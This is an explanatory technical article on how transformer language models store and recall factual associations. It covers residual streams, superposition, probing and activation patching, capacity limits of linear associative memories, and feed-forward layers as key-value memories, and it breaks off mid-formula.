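# How transformers store and recall facts, and how much of this a linear readout captures

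## Background: what happens between a prompt and a recalled fact

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Much of the training text states facts, so a trained model can complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" even though nobody entered that fact by hand. The weights must therefore store the association between the man and the instrument, and some computation must retrieve it when the model processes the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, have studied this kind of recall closely because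 test prompts are easy to write and the answers are easy to check.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, write the fact as the triple (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Other facts can share the relation, as (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) does. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object, which some authors call the attribute.

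### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the early research on recall. Suppose the tokens are "Miles", "Davis", "plays" and "the". The model looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. The vector at each position has a fixed length $d$ (4,096 numbers in GPT-J) and passes through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$.

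Each layer adds two things to it. In notation adapted from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and without constant bias terms:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j}\sum_{c \le i} A_{ic}^{\ell,j}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,j}\, \gamma(h_c^{\ell-1})$$

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_{out}^{\ell}\, \sigma\big(W_{in}^{\ell}\, \gamma(h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\big)$$

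A transformer keeps a running sum for each token. At any depth, this sum equals the token's original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so layer 20 can use something that layer 5 added.

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, indexed by $j$, which work in parallel and add their results. The weight $A_{ic}$ sets how much a head brings from position $c$ to position $i$. To compute it, the head multiplies the states at $i$ and $c$ by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results, which gives a score. A softmax then turns the scores for all the available positions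 into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head carries over from the positions it attends to. The condition $c \le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the state at "Davis" can take in "Miles" but not "plays" or "the".

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, produces $m_i^{\ell}$ from one position at a time. Its first matrix expands the state into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times the length of the state. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets the negative numbers to zero or close to it, and the second matrix maps the result back to length $d$. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so its feed-forward layer takes only $h_i^{\ell-1}$ as input. Many newer models add a third matrix that scales the neurons. The function $\gamma$ normalises vectors to keep their size within bounds.

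After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the final position, "the", and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives each token a score, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "trumpet" has the highest score, the model has recalled the fact. Since the unembedding acts only on the final position, information about Miles Davis computed at position two can affect the prediction only if an attention head moves it to later positions.

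### Which of these steps are linear

A map is linear if the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs, and it scales with its input; an affine map is a linear map plus a constant. Much of the transformer passes this test. Every matrix multiplication is linear, including the unembedding, and so is every addition to the residual stream. The exceptions are the attention weights, the function $\sigma$ and the normalisation. (The final softmax is nonlinear too, but it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged.)

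Two of these exceptions, attention and normalisation, disappear if part of the computation is held fixed. An attention head is nonlinear because $A$ depends on the hidden states. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model twice, recording every head's attention pattern in the first run and reusing those patterns in the second. With its pattern frozen, a head's output is a weighted sum of matrix products, so it is linear in the states it draws on. The small models they studied had attention but no feed-forward layers, and the study left normalisation aside, so freezing the patterns made the whole path from tokens to scores linear. Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts by learned constants. Only the division is nonlinear, so the whole operation is affine if the standard deviation is held fixed.

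Elhage and colleagues say that the approach that works for attention fails for feed-forward layers because of their activation function. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A feed-forward layer can still be approximated linearly near a particular input by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the output, but the approximation may not hold for inputs further away. Linear relational embeddings, which approximate the step from subject to object with one affine map per relation, start from Jacobians of this kind, so experiments are needed to find out how widely they apply.

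### Many directions in one vector

By the middle of the network, the state at "Davis" has to hold facts such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet, that he was born in Alton, Illinois, and perhaps that the current token is a surname. The usual account is that each piece of information corresponds to a direction, and that the state is a weighted sum of these directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles.

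*High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) builds a vector by setting each of its $d$ coordinates to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ with a separate coin toss, so every vector has length one. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$ with equal chance, so the terms mostly cancel. The sum has mean zero and variance $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees. The coin toss isn't essential, since *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere.

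Random directions overlap little even in large collections. Among $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any one direction and the others grows only as about $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much superposition is there*, applies this to realistic widths. Ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions have a smaller worst-case overlap than 100,000 directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

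Superposition means adding several pieces of information together in one vector, in directions that overlap little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used the term for the case where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and showed small trained networks doing this. It drew only cautious conclusions about real networks. The arithmetic for random directions is also only a guide, because there is no reason to expect training to place related features at random.

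The price of packing is interference. Write the state as $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ its strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a linear readout along a direction $v_i$ into signal and cross-talk:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

Suppose a state of width 4,096 is the sum of 100 random unit directions, and the readout takes its dot product with one of them. The signal is 1, and cross-talk from the other 99 has a typical size of $\sqrt{99/4096}$, or about 0.16. For a direction absent from the sum, the signal is 0 and the error is about the same size, so present and absent features are easy to tell apart. With 4,000 directions in the sum, the error would be about as large as the signal. The error depends far more on how many features are active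 at once than on how many the model can represent.

A nonlinear readout can recover more of the information in a state than a linear one can. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two rarely active features share a single dimension, one adding +1 and the other −1. A readout that keeps the positive part for one feature and the negative part for the other errs only when both are active, and becomes nearly perfect as they grow rarer. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

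### Where researchers look, and what they score

Most studies of recall use the hidden state at the last token of the subject. A name often spans several tokens ("Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea"), and because a token cannot attend to later ones, only the last can draw on all the others. Geva and colleagues also tested this choice empirically. The position is also convenient when the relation follows the subject, as in "Miles Davis plays the", because the state at "Davis" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his instrument or his birthplace. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before the subject, so the state at "France" can depend on the relation.

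Researchers conventionally score only the first token of the answer, because the state at the end of the prompt determines only one token. An object such as "Washington" may begin with the fragment "Wash", which Geva and colleagues count as the attribute. However, different objects can share a first token. Hernandez and colleagues found that, for GPT-J, the first token identifies every object in 33 of their 47 relations, but their 69 universities have only 37 distinct first tokens, since many are named "University of" somewhere, and their 968 fathers have only 400. LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so every president's birth year starts with "1". A high score on a relation with shared first tokens may not show that the model recalled the right object.

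Two datasets recur in this research. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact to test edits to a model's facts. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false alternative object and adds paraphrased prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects. The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues covers 47 relations with about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Of these relations, 26 are factual, 8 involve common sense, 6 are linguistic (such as a verb's past tense) and 7 record biases (such as the gender a model links to an occupation). The two datasets overlap, since 20 of the 26 factual relations come from CounterFact. Both Geva and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model under study answered correctly, which for GPT-J left 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples in the 47-relation set. Their findings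 therefore describe successful recall and may not apply to facts a model recalls unreliably.

### Reading a state and testing whether the model uses it

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state, for instance a musician's instrument from the state at the end of the musician's name. If the probe succeeds on new names, the state holds the information in a form the probe can extract. However, the probe may have learned the task from its own training data, in which case its score overstates what the model represents. The model also may not use the information when it answers, which is why Meng and colleagues object that probing is dissociated from the network's behaviour.

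Activation patching addresses the second doubt by changing the model's activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that state was enough, in that context, to change the outcome. Causal tracing, a variant that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, first adds noise to the subject and then restores individual states.

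An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The state may be irrelevant, or the same information may have reached the output by another route. Hernandez and colleagues describe one such route. When a late layer is patched, later token positions have already drawn on the original subject at earlier layers. So neither tool is enough on its own to establish the mechanism. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can read the feature, and above that is the claim that changing the feature changes behaviour. The top level requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

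### Facts in the weights and associations in the prompt

The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" doesn't contain the word "trumpet", so a model that completes it correctly has to get the association from its weights. A prompt can also supply the association, as in "Ana plays the oboe. Ana plays the", and then the model can copy it. In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this, which they call induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Only the first kind of association has to be stored in the weights, and from here on "fact" means an association stored that way.

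A stored fact and a statement in the prompt can compete to determine the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then left a third statement unfinished. The model ranked the true object first in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Yet an affine readout for the relation, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true object first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. So in many of these runs, the stored fact was still readable at the subject even though the output followed the prompt.

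## Storing associations in a single weight matrix

The smallest part of a transformer that could hold facts is one weight matrix. Take $p$ subjects, each with an input vector $e_i$, and let $u_i$ be the output vector of the object that belongs to subject $i$. All the vectors have length $d$ and stay fixed, so only the $d \times d$ matrix $W$ is open to choice. $W$ stores the associations if every subject gives its own object the highest score:

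$$u_i \cdot W e_i > u_j \cdot W e_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } j \neq i$$

A matrix that does this is a linear associative memory. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) introduced the problem in this form, and *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with countries and capitals. Multiplying the vector for France by $W$ has to give a vector whose dot product with the vector for Paris is larger than its dot product with the vector for any other capital on the list. A transformer's unembedding makes the same kind of comparison when it scores the vocabulary.

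Choosing the right output from a fixed list requires less than reproducing $u_i$ exactly. Hopfield networks, a kind of associative memory from the 1980s, have to reproduce a stored pattern, and they hold only about $0.14d$ patterns. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that choosing from a fixed list raises the number of associations that can be stored from order $d$ to order $d^2$.

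### The Hebbian rule and its noise

James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen both described memories of this kind in 1972, Kohonen under the name "correlation matrix memories". The construction adds up one outer product per association:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{p} u_k e_k^\top$$

Each term is a $d \times d$ matrix that contains every product of an entry of $u_k$ with an entry of $e_k$. The name "Hebbian" comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. We can add or delete an association by adding or subtracting its term, without using the others.

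To see why the rule works, multiply $W$ by the vector of subject $i$:

$$W e_i = (e_i \cdot e_i)\, u_i + \sum_{k \neq i} (e_k \cdot e_i)\, u_k$$

With unit-length vectors, the first term equals $u_i$, the output we want. The sum is interference from the other associations, each weighted by how much its subject overlaps with subject $i$. If the input vectors are at right angles to one another, the interference is zero, and the matrix perfectly recalls distinct objects whose vectors are also at right angles. But a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ such directions, so the matrix can store at most $d$ pairs this way.

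With random directions, whose dot products have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the correct object scores

$$u_i \cdot W e_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} (e_k \cdot e_i)(u_k \cdot u_i)$$

Each product in the sum has mean zero and variance $1/d \times 1/d = 1/d^2$. There are $p-1$ of them and they are uncorrelated, so the variances add up to about $p/d^2$, and the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p}/d$. A wrong object's score contains nearly the same noise but lacks the 1. (It also contains two terms of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, from the overlap between the two objects and between the two subjects, which matter little once $p$ is much larger than $d$.)

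For recall to succeed, the correct object must score higher than every other object. The largest of $p$ independent Gaussian numbers is about $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$ standard deviations above their mean. Suppose that $d = 1{,}000$. With 10,000 pairs, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the highest-scoring wrong object scores about 0.43, well below the correct object's score of about 1. With 50,000 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the highest wrong score is about 1.04. The correct score also varies by 0.22 around 1, so recall fails for a large share of the subjects.

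Perfect recall fails earlier, because among thousands of subjects there will be a few for which a wrong object happens to score higher than the correct one. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, estimate the limit by comparing the correct object with one competitor at a time. The correct object's score minus the competitor's has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}/d$, so it is negative with a probability of roughly $e^{-d^2/4p}$. There are about $p^2$ such comparisons, and the expected number of failures, $p^2 e^{-d^2/4p}$, goes to zero only if $d^2 > 8\,p \ln p$. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the Hebbian rule recalls every pair under this condition, and they state that the rule needs a constant of at least 8. For $d = 1{,}000$ the limit is about 13,000 pairs.

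### Storage nearly proportional to the number of weights

Random vectors therefore allow far more storage than orthogonal ones, even under this crude rule. Nichani and colleagues had already proved a looser version. If $d^2$ exceeds $p$ times a power of $\log p$, the Hebbian matrix ranks every object correctly with high probability over the choice of random unit vectors. The matrix has $d^2$ weights, so the number of associations it can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. At GPT-J's width of 4,096, a square matrix has 16.8 million weights and could hold about 170,000 pairs with random vectors under the Hebbian rule, compared with at most 4,096 with orthogonal ones.

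Nichani and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds after rounding each weight to a number of bits that grows only as $\log d$. It also extends to matrices of rank $m$, which send all inputs into an $m$-dimensional subspace and can store $md$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. No scheme could do much better, because storing associations requires a minimum number of bits. If each of $p$ subjects has an object picked at random from $M$ candidates, any learner needs at least about $p \log_2 M$ bits to reproduce all of them.

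The same study trained linear memories on random embeddings and searched for the largest set of pairs that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number of weights required grew in proportion to $p \log p$. This suggested how the true limit scales, but did not determine the constant. The Hebbian rule was also only one way to choose the matrix.

### The best possible matrix

Two groups settled the constant in 2026. With natural logarithms, and in the limit of large $d$ and $p$, some matrix stores all $p$ associations if

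$$\frac{p \ln p}{d^2} < \frac{1}{2}$$

and no matrix does if the ratio is above 1/2. This ratio is called the load. The optimum is four times the Hebbian limit of 1/8. At width 1,000 it corresponds to about 46,000 pairs, and at width 4,096 to about 630,000. Naming one object out of $p$ takes $\log_2 p$ bits, so a full matrix holds about 0.72 bits per weight.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) obtains the number from a simplified problem. In the original problem, all the subjects share one list of objects, so changing $W$ to help one subject alters the competition for others in a correlated way, which makes the calculation intractable. The simplified, decoupled model gives each subject its own independent list of random competitors. A matrix chosen independently of the data then gets any one association right with probability $1/p$, and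 all of them with probability $p^{-p} = e^{-p \ln p}$. Since the matrix has $d^2$ adjustable weights, storage should start to fail when $p \ln p$ reaches some fixed multiple of $d^2$.

Giorlandino and colleagues found the multiple by using the replica method from statistical physics to compute the volume of the set of matrices that satisfy every constraint. This volume shrinks to zero as the load approaches 1/2. The replica method is not rigorous, but they later proved the threshold for the decoupled model by other means. They also trained matrices on both problems, at widths up to 150 for the decoupled problem and 500 for the original, and found that accuracy collapsed at the same load in both.

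Barnfield and colleagues proved the result for the original problem. They construct a matrix that works below the threshold, but above it they have to rule out every matrix, even those designed with full knowledge of the vectors. To do this, they write each comparison as a matrix, $A_{ij} = (u_i - u_j)\, e_i^\top$. $W$ ranks object $i$ above object $j$ for subject $i$ exactly when multiplying the matching entries of $W$ and $A_{ij}$ and summing the results gives a positive number. If some combination of the $A_{ij}$ with positive coefficients adds up to the zero matrix, then no $W$ can satisfy all the comparisons, because multiplying and summing that combination with $W$ in the same way would have to give a number that is both zero and positive. They show that such a combination almost always exists above the threshold.

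### Matrices of limited rank

Many matrices in a transformer have a rank well below $d$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ of a single attention head is one example, since the head passes everything through a narrow space. Giorlandino and colleagues extended their calculation to rank $\kappa d$, where $\kappa$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and report these thresholds for the load:

| Rank of the matrix | Largest load |
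|---|---|
| $d/4$ | about 0.31 |
| $d/2$ | about 0.46 |
| $d$ | 0.50 |

(Their formula gives 0.45 at half rank, slightly below the figure they quote.) Halving the full rank reduces the capacity by roughly a tenth, and cutting it to a quarter leaves about 60% of the capacity.

The formula explains why the loss is so uneven. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches space in different directions. According to the calculation, an optimal full-rank matrix at its limit has the same distribution of singular values as a matrix of random numbers, and a rank-limited one keeps only the top fraction $\kappa$ of those values. Capacity is proportional to the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, so discarding the smaller half reduces capacity only slightly. The singular values of trained matrices closely matched the prediction.

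Giorlandino and colleagues proved the rank-limited thresholds in full for the decoupled model. For the original problem, they proved that a matrix of a given rank can store this many associations, but nobody has yet proved that it cannot store more. In their simulations, the two problems again behaved alike.

### Real widths are far from the limit

At the widths that researchers can test, matrices store noticeably more than the limiting formula predicts. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the largest load without errors at widths from 24 to 512 and found that it fell very slowly towards 1/2, with the difference shrinking roughly as $1/\ln p$. A straight-line fit to their results from width 180 upwards gives $0.50 \pm 0.01$ at infinite width. The convergence is slow because the formula estimates the strongest competitor, the maximum of $p$ Gaussian numbers, as $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$, which is somewhat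 too high for any realistic $p$, and this error shrinks only logarithmically.

Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula for the smallest width that suffices:

$$d^2 \approx p\,(2 \ln p - 3 \ln \ln p)$$

They derived the correction from a simpler model in which the scores vary independently. It hasn't been proved for the real problem, but when they fitted the coefficient of $\ln \ln p$ to their own simulations, they got −2.97. For $d = 1{,}000$, the formula gives about 67,000 pairs instead of 46,000. If the formula is right, the 50,000 pairs that are too many for the Hebbian rule would still fit into a better-chosen matrix of the same size.

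### How the optimal matrix beats the Hebbian one

The competing scores are the same for both matrices, so the difference must come from the scores they give correct objects. At $d = 1{,}000$ and $p = 30{,}000$, the Hebbian rule gives correct objects an average score of 5.8, measured in units of the noise, while the strongest competitor scores about 4.5. The correct object therefore wins for an average subject. But correct scores vary by one unit from subject to subject, and roughly one subject in ten loses because its correct score is more than about 1.2 units below average. Other subjects' correct scores beat the strongest competitor by two or three units, but the extra margin doesn't improve recall.

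The optimal matrix makes the correct scores more even. When Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices of width 150, the scores of wrong objects followed the same bell curve as under the Hebbian rule, so training had not lowered them. Below capacity, the correct scores fell in a narrow band just above the highest wrong score, with much less spread than the noise. Their theory predicts this pattern too, with each correct score settling near the lowest value that still beats the wrong scores. The band spreads out and overlaps with the wrong scores only when the load passes the threshold.

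Barnfield and colleagues observe that the Hebbian rule already works for a typical subject up to the optimal load of 1/2, and falls short of perfect recall only because it fails for an unlucky minority. So they set aside a small share of the $d$ coordinates and store all the associations in the rest by the Hebbian rule. Then they find the subjects whose correct score doesn't beat the strongest competitor by enough. For these alone, they add outer products in the reserved coordinates, each scaled to make up that subject's shortfall. (Methods for editing facts in trained models also add outer products.) Few subjects need repair, so the repairs add little noise, and the reserved share can shrink towards zero as $p$ grows.

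### If the right object only has to be near the top

The factor $\ln p$ appears in all these limits because the correct score has to exceed every competitor's. A transformer may not always need that, since later layers can add evidence. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also study a looser criterion, under which the correct score only has to exceed the average of the strongest competitors' scores, for example the top 1%. An object that meets this criterion is always among the top 1% itself.

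The capacity then becomes a fixed multiple of $d^2$, without the logarithm. Their formula gives about $0.12\,d^2$ associations when the right object must rank in the top 1%, or about 120,000 at width 1,000, and all but a vanishing share of subjects meet this criterion. Past such limits, recall degrades gradually. With a million pairs at this width, as many as there are weights, the Hebbian rule would still rank the right object above about 84% of its competitors for a typical subject.

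### What the model leaves out

These results assume that the vectors are random and independent of one another. Giorlandino and colleagues show that the threshold stays the same if the coordinates are correlated or some vary more than others, because $W$ can compensate. Similar subjects can interfere with each other, however. Suppose that the vectors for two neighbouring towns have a dot product of 0.5, where random ones would have 0.03. Under the Hebbian rule, looking up one town then adds 0.5 to the score of the other town's object. A network that learns its embeddings can arrange them to make storage easier, but in this model they are fixed.

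The model also gives every subject its own object. Real relations seldom do, since thousands of musicians play the trumpet. Nichani and colleagues warn that when subjects share objects, the capacity may drop to as little as $d$. The noise calculation shows why. If $n$ subjects share an object, the Hebbian matrix contains that object's vector $n$ times, paired with $n$ different inputs. The overlaps of these inputs with the current subject all add to the same object's score, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/d}$. For example, if 10,000 people each speak one of five languages, with 2,000 speakers per language, and the width is 1,000, the noise is 1.4, which is larger than the signal. If each person had a distinct object, the noise would be only 0.10. By this measure, a relation with few possible answers is harder for a single matrix to store than one with many, even though each answer carries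 less information.

The limits also assume that all associations enter the matrix with equal strength. Some facts occur in text far more often than others, and a matrix that adds them up as they occur gives the common ones more weight. Let $q_k$ be the weight of the $k$-th most frequent association. The correct object for subject $i$ then scores about $q_i$, but the object of the most frequent association scores about $q_1/\sqrt{d}$ for any subject, because the inputs overlap by chance. Associations whose weight falls below that level are lost. Kim and colleagues study weights that fall off as $k^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, and find that one step of ordinary gradient descent recovers only about the $d^{1/(2a)}$ most frequent associations. For $a = 1.5$ and $d = 1{,}000$ that is about ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Counting every association once, however often it has appeared, makes the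 weights equal and avoids the problem. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), which builds on the work of Cabannes and colleagues, this scheme achieves the best error rate of any method based on random embeddings.

Finally, a single matrix is linear, so if the input is a subject vector plus a relation vector, each object's score is one number that depends on the subject plus another that depends on the relation. The matrix can give higher scores to objects connected with France and to objects that are capitals, and Paris may have the highest total. But it cannot store an answer that depends on the particular combination of subject and relation. A feed-forward layer can respond to such combinations because it is nonlinear.

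## Storing facts in a feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Without that function, the matrices would reduce to a single matrix, and the layer would be another linear memory.

### Neurons as keys and values

Let $k_i$ be row $i$ of the first matrix, $W_{in}$, and let $v_i$ be column $i$ of the second, $W_{out}$. For an input $x$ and $m$ neurons, and without bias terms, the layer computes

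$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The first matrix compares the input with $m$ keys. The function $\sigma$ turns each dot product into a coefficient, which is zero or close to it if the match is poor. The second matrix adds up the values $v_i$, weighted by these coefficients. Later studies of fact storage usually credit this interpretation to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, though *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. Attention also weights values by how well their keys match, but its weights have to sum to one. The coefficients in a feed-forward layer don't, so many neurons can be strongly active at once.

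Suppose Ana was born in Paris and works in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and works in Paris. For a linear map, the score of Paris minus the score of Rome is one number for the person plus another for the relation. This difference must be positive for Ana's birthplace and Ben's workplace, and negative for Ana's workplace and Ben's birthplace. But each of these pairs includes both people and both relations once, so the two differences in each pair add up to the same total. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear map can store these four facts.

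Four neurons can. Give the two people and the two relations unit vectors at right angles to one another, and let the input be the sum of a person and a relation. Each neuron's key is the sum for one fact, its bias is −1, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input "Ana + born in", the layer computes:

| Key | Dot product | With bias | After ReLU | Value |
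|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana + born in | 2 | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| Ana + works in | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rome |
| Ben + born in | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rome |
| Ben + works in | 0 | −1 | 0 | Paris |

The output is the vector for Paris. Without the ReLU, the last neuron would contribute −1 times that vector and cancel the first neuron's contribution.

This layout uses one neuron per fact. A neuron in GPT-J has 8,192 weights, whereas the best linear matrix of the same width needs only about 27 weights per association. GPT-J also has only about 459,000 neurons in total. To store facts efficiently, a layer has to spread each of them over many neurons.

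### Patterns in a trained model

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 passages shared, and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers had more to do with meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer was most active on passages about television shows.

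"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" interprets each neuron's value vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, then compares the top-scoring token with the token that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In later layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. So some upper-layer neurons link a pattern to its likely continuation, but the test found no such link for most of them.

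A single neuron also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of each of its values. The patterns were mostly features of text, so the study is good evidence that neurons detect patterns but weak evidence that any of them stores a fact about a particular subject. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares individual neurons with networks trained to split hidden states into interpretable features.

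### A one-layer transformer that stores facts

Nichani and colleagues constructed weights that let a one-layer transformer recall every fact in a synthetic task. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token at random positions, filler tokens elsewhere, and an end marker, where the model must predict the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. Each relation has its own set of at most $D$ possible answers, and no answer belongs to two relations. For example, no capital city is also a president. The token vectors are random and fixed.

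Attention first has to pick out the subject and the relation from the filler tokens. Each head's weights give high attention scores to a particular set of subject and relation tokens when the model processes the end marker. This set can contain only about $d$ tokens, so several heads have to divide the vocabulary between them. After this step, either attention or the feed-forward layer can supply the answer.

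If attention stores the facts, the matrix $W_{OV}$ maps each subject and each relation to the sum of all its answers. For "France" and "capital", the first sum contains France's capital and its president, and the second contains every capital. Adding the two sums gives Paris the highest score because only Paris appears in both. This method assumes that relations don't share answers. In the example of Ana and Ben, every person and every relation would contribute both Paris and Rome, so the two cities would tie.

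If the feed-forward layer stores the facts, attention only copies the subject and relation vectors to the end marker and adds them. The feed-forward layer then maps each sum to its answer. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, the keys are random vectors that have nothing to do with any fact, and the values contain all the facts at once. Let $e_p$ be the input for fact $p$ and $u_p$ the vector of its answer. In simplified form,

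$$v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} h_q(k_i \cdot e_p)\, u_p \quad\text{gives}\quad \mathrm{FF}(x) \approx \sum_p (e_p \cdot x)^q\, u_p$$

where $h_q$ is a particular polynomial of degree $q$ and the approximation needs enough neurons. With $q = 1$, this is the Hebbian rule. A higher $q$ reduces interference, because a small overlap becomes much smaller when raised to a power. At width 1,000, a typical overlap of 0.03 between random vectors becomes 0.00003 for $q = 3$.

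Raising the overlap to the power $q$ also separates facts that share a subject or a relation. If we scale the inputs to unit length, "Ana + born in" has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.5 with "Ana + works in" and "Ben + born in", and 0 with "Ben + works in". Paris therefore scores 1 and Rome scores $2 \times 0.5^q$, so they tie for $q = 1$, but Rome's score drops to 0.5 for $q = 2$.

Nichani and colleagues prove that this second design needs about $SR$ feed-forward weights, up to logarithmic factors, and at least about as many neurons as there are facts sharing the most common answer. The attention-only design needs about $(S+R) \times \max(R, D)$ weights, which is close to the number of facts only if a relation has no more possible answers than there are relations. Real relations such as "born in" have thousands of answers, so the attention-only design would need more weights to store them.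 Storing the facts takes at least about $SR \log_2 D$ bits, counted as for a single matrix.

In experiments with eight answers per relation, the number of facts a trained model could recall grew in proportion to its total parameter count, across many splits between attention and feed-forward weights. On a set of 1,024 facts, Nichani and colleagues could shrink one part and enlarge the other with little loss of accuracy, as long as attention remained large enough to find the subject and relation.

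### Building a compact memory

The logarithmic factors in that proof are large. For $F$ facts with $F$ different answers, the guarantee requires on the order of $F (\log F)^{12}$ parameters, according to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the same bit count gives a minimum on the order of $F \log F$.

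A layer that reproduced each answer's vector exactly would have to produce $d$ numbers per fact and would need about $dF$ parameters. Dugan and colleagues save parameters by having the layer compute a short code for the answer and then expand it:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = B\,E\,\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ax)\big)$$

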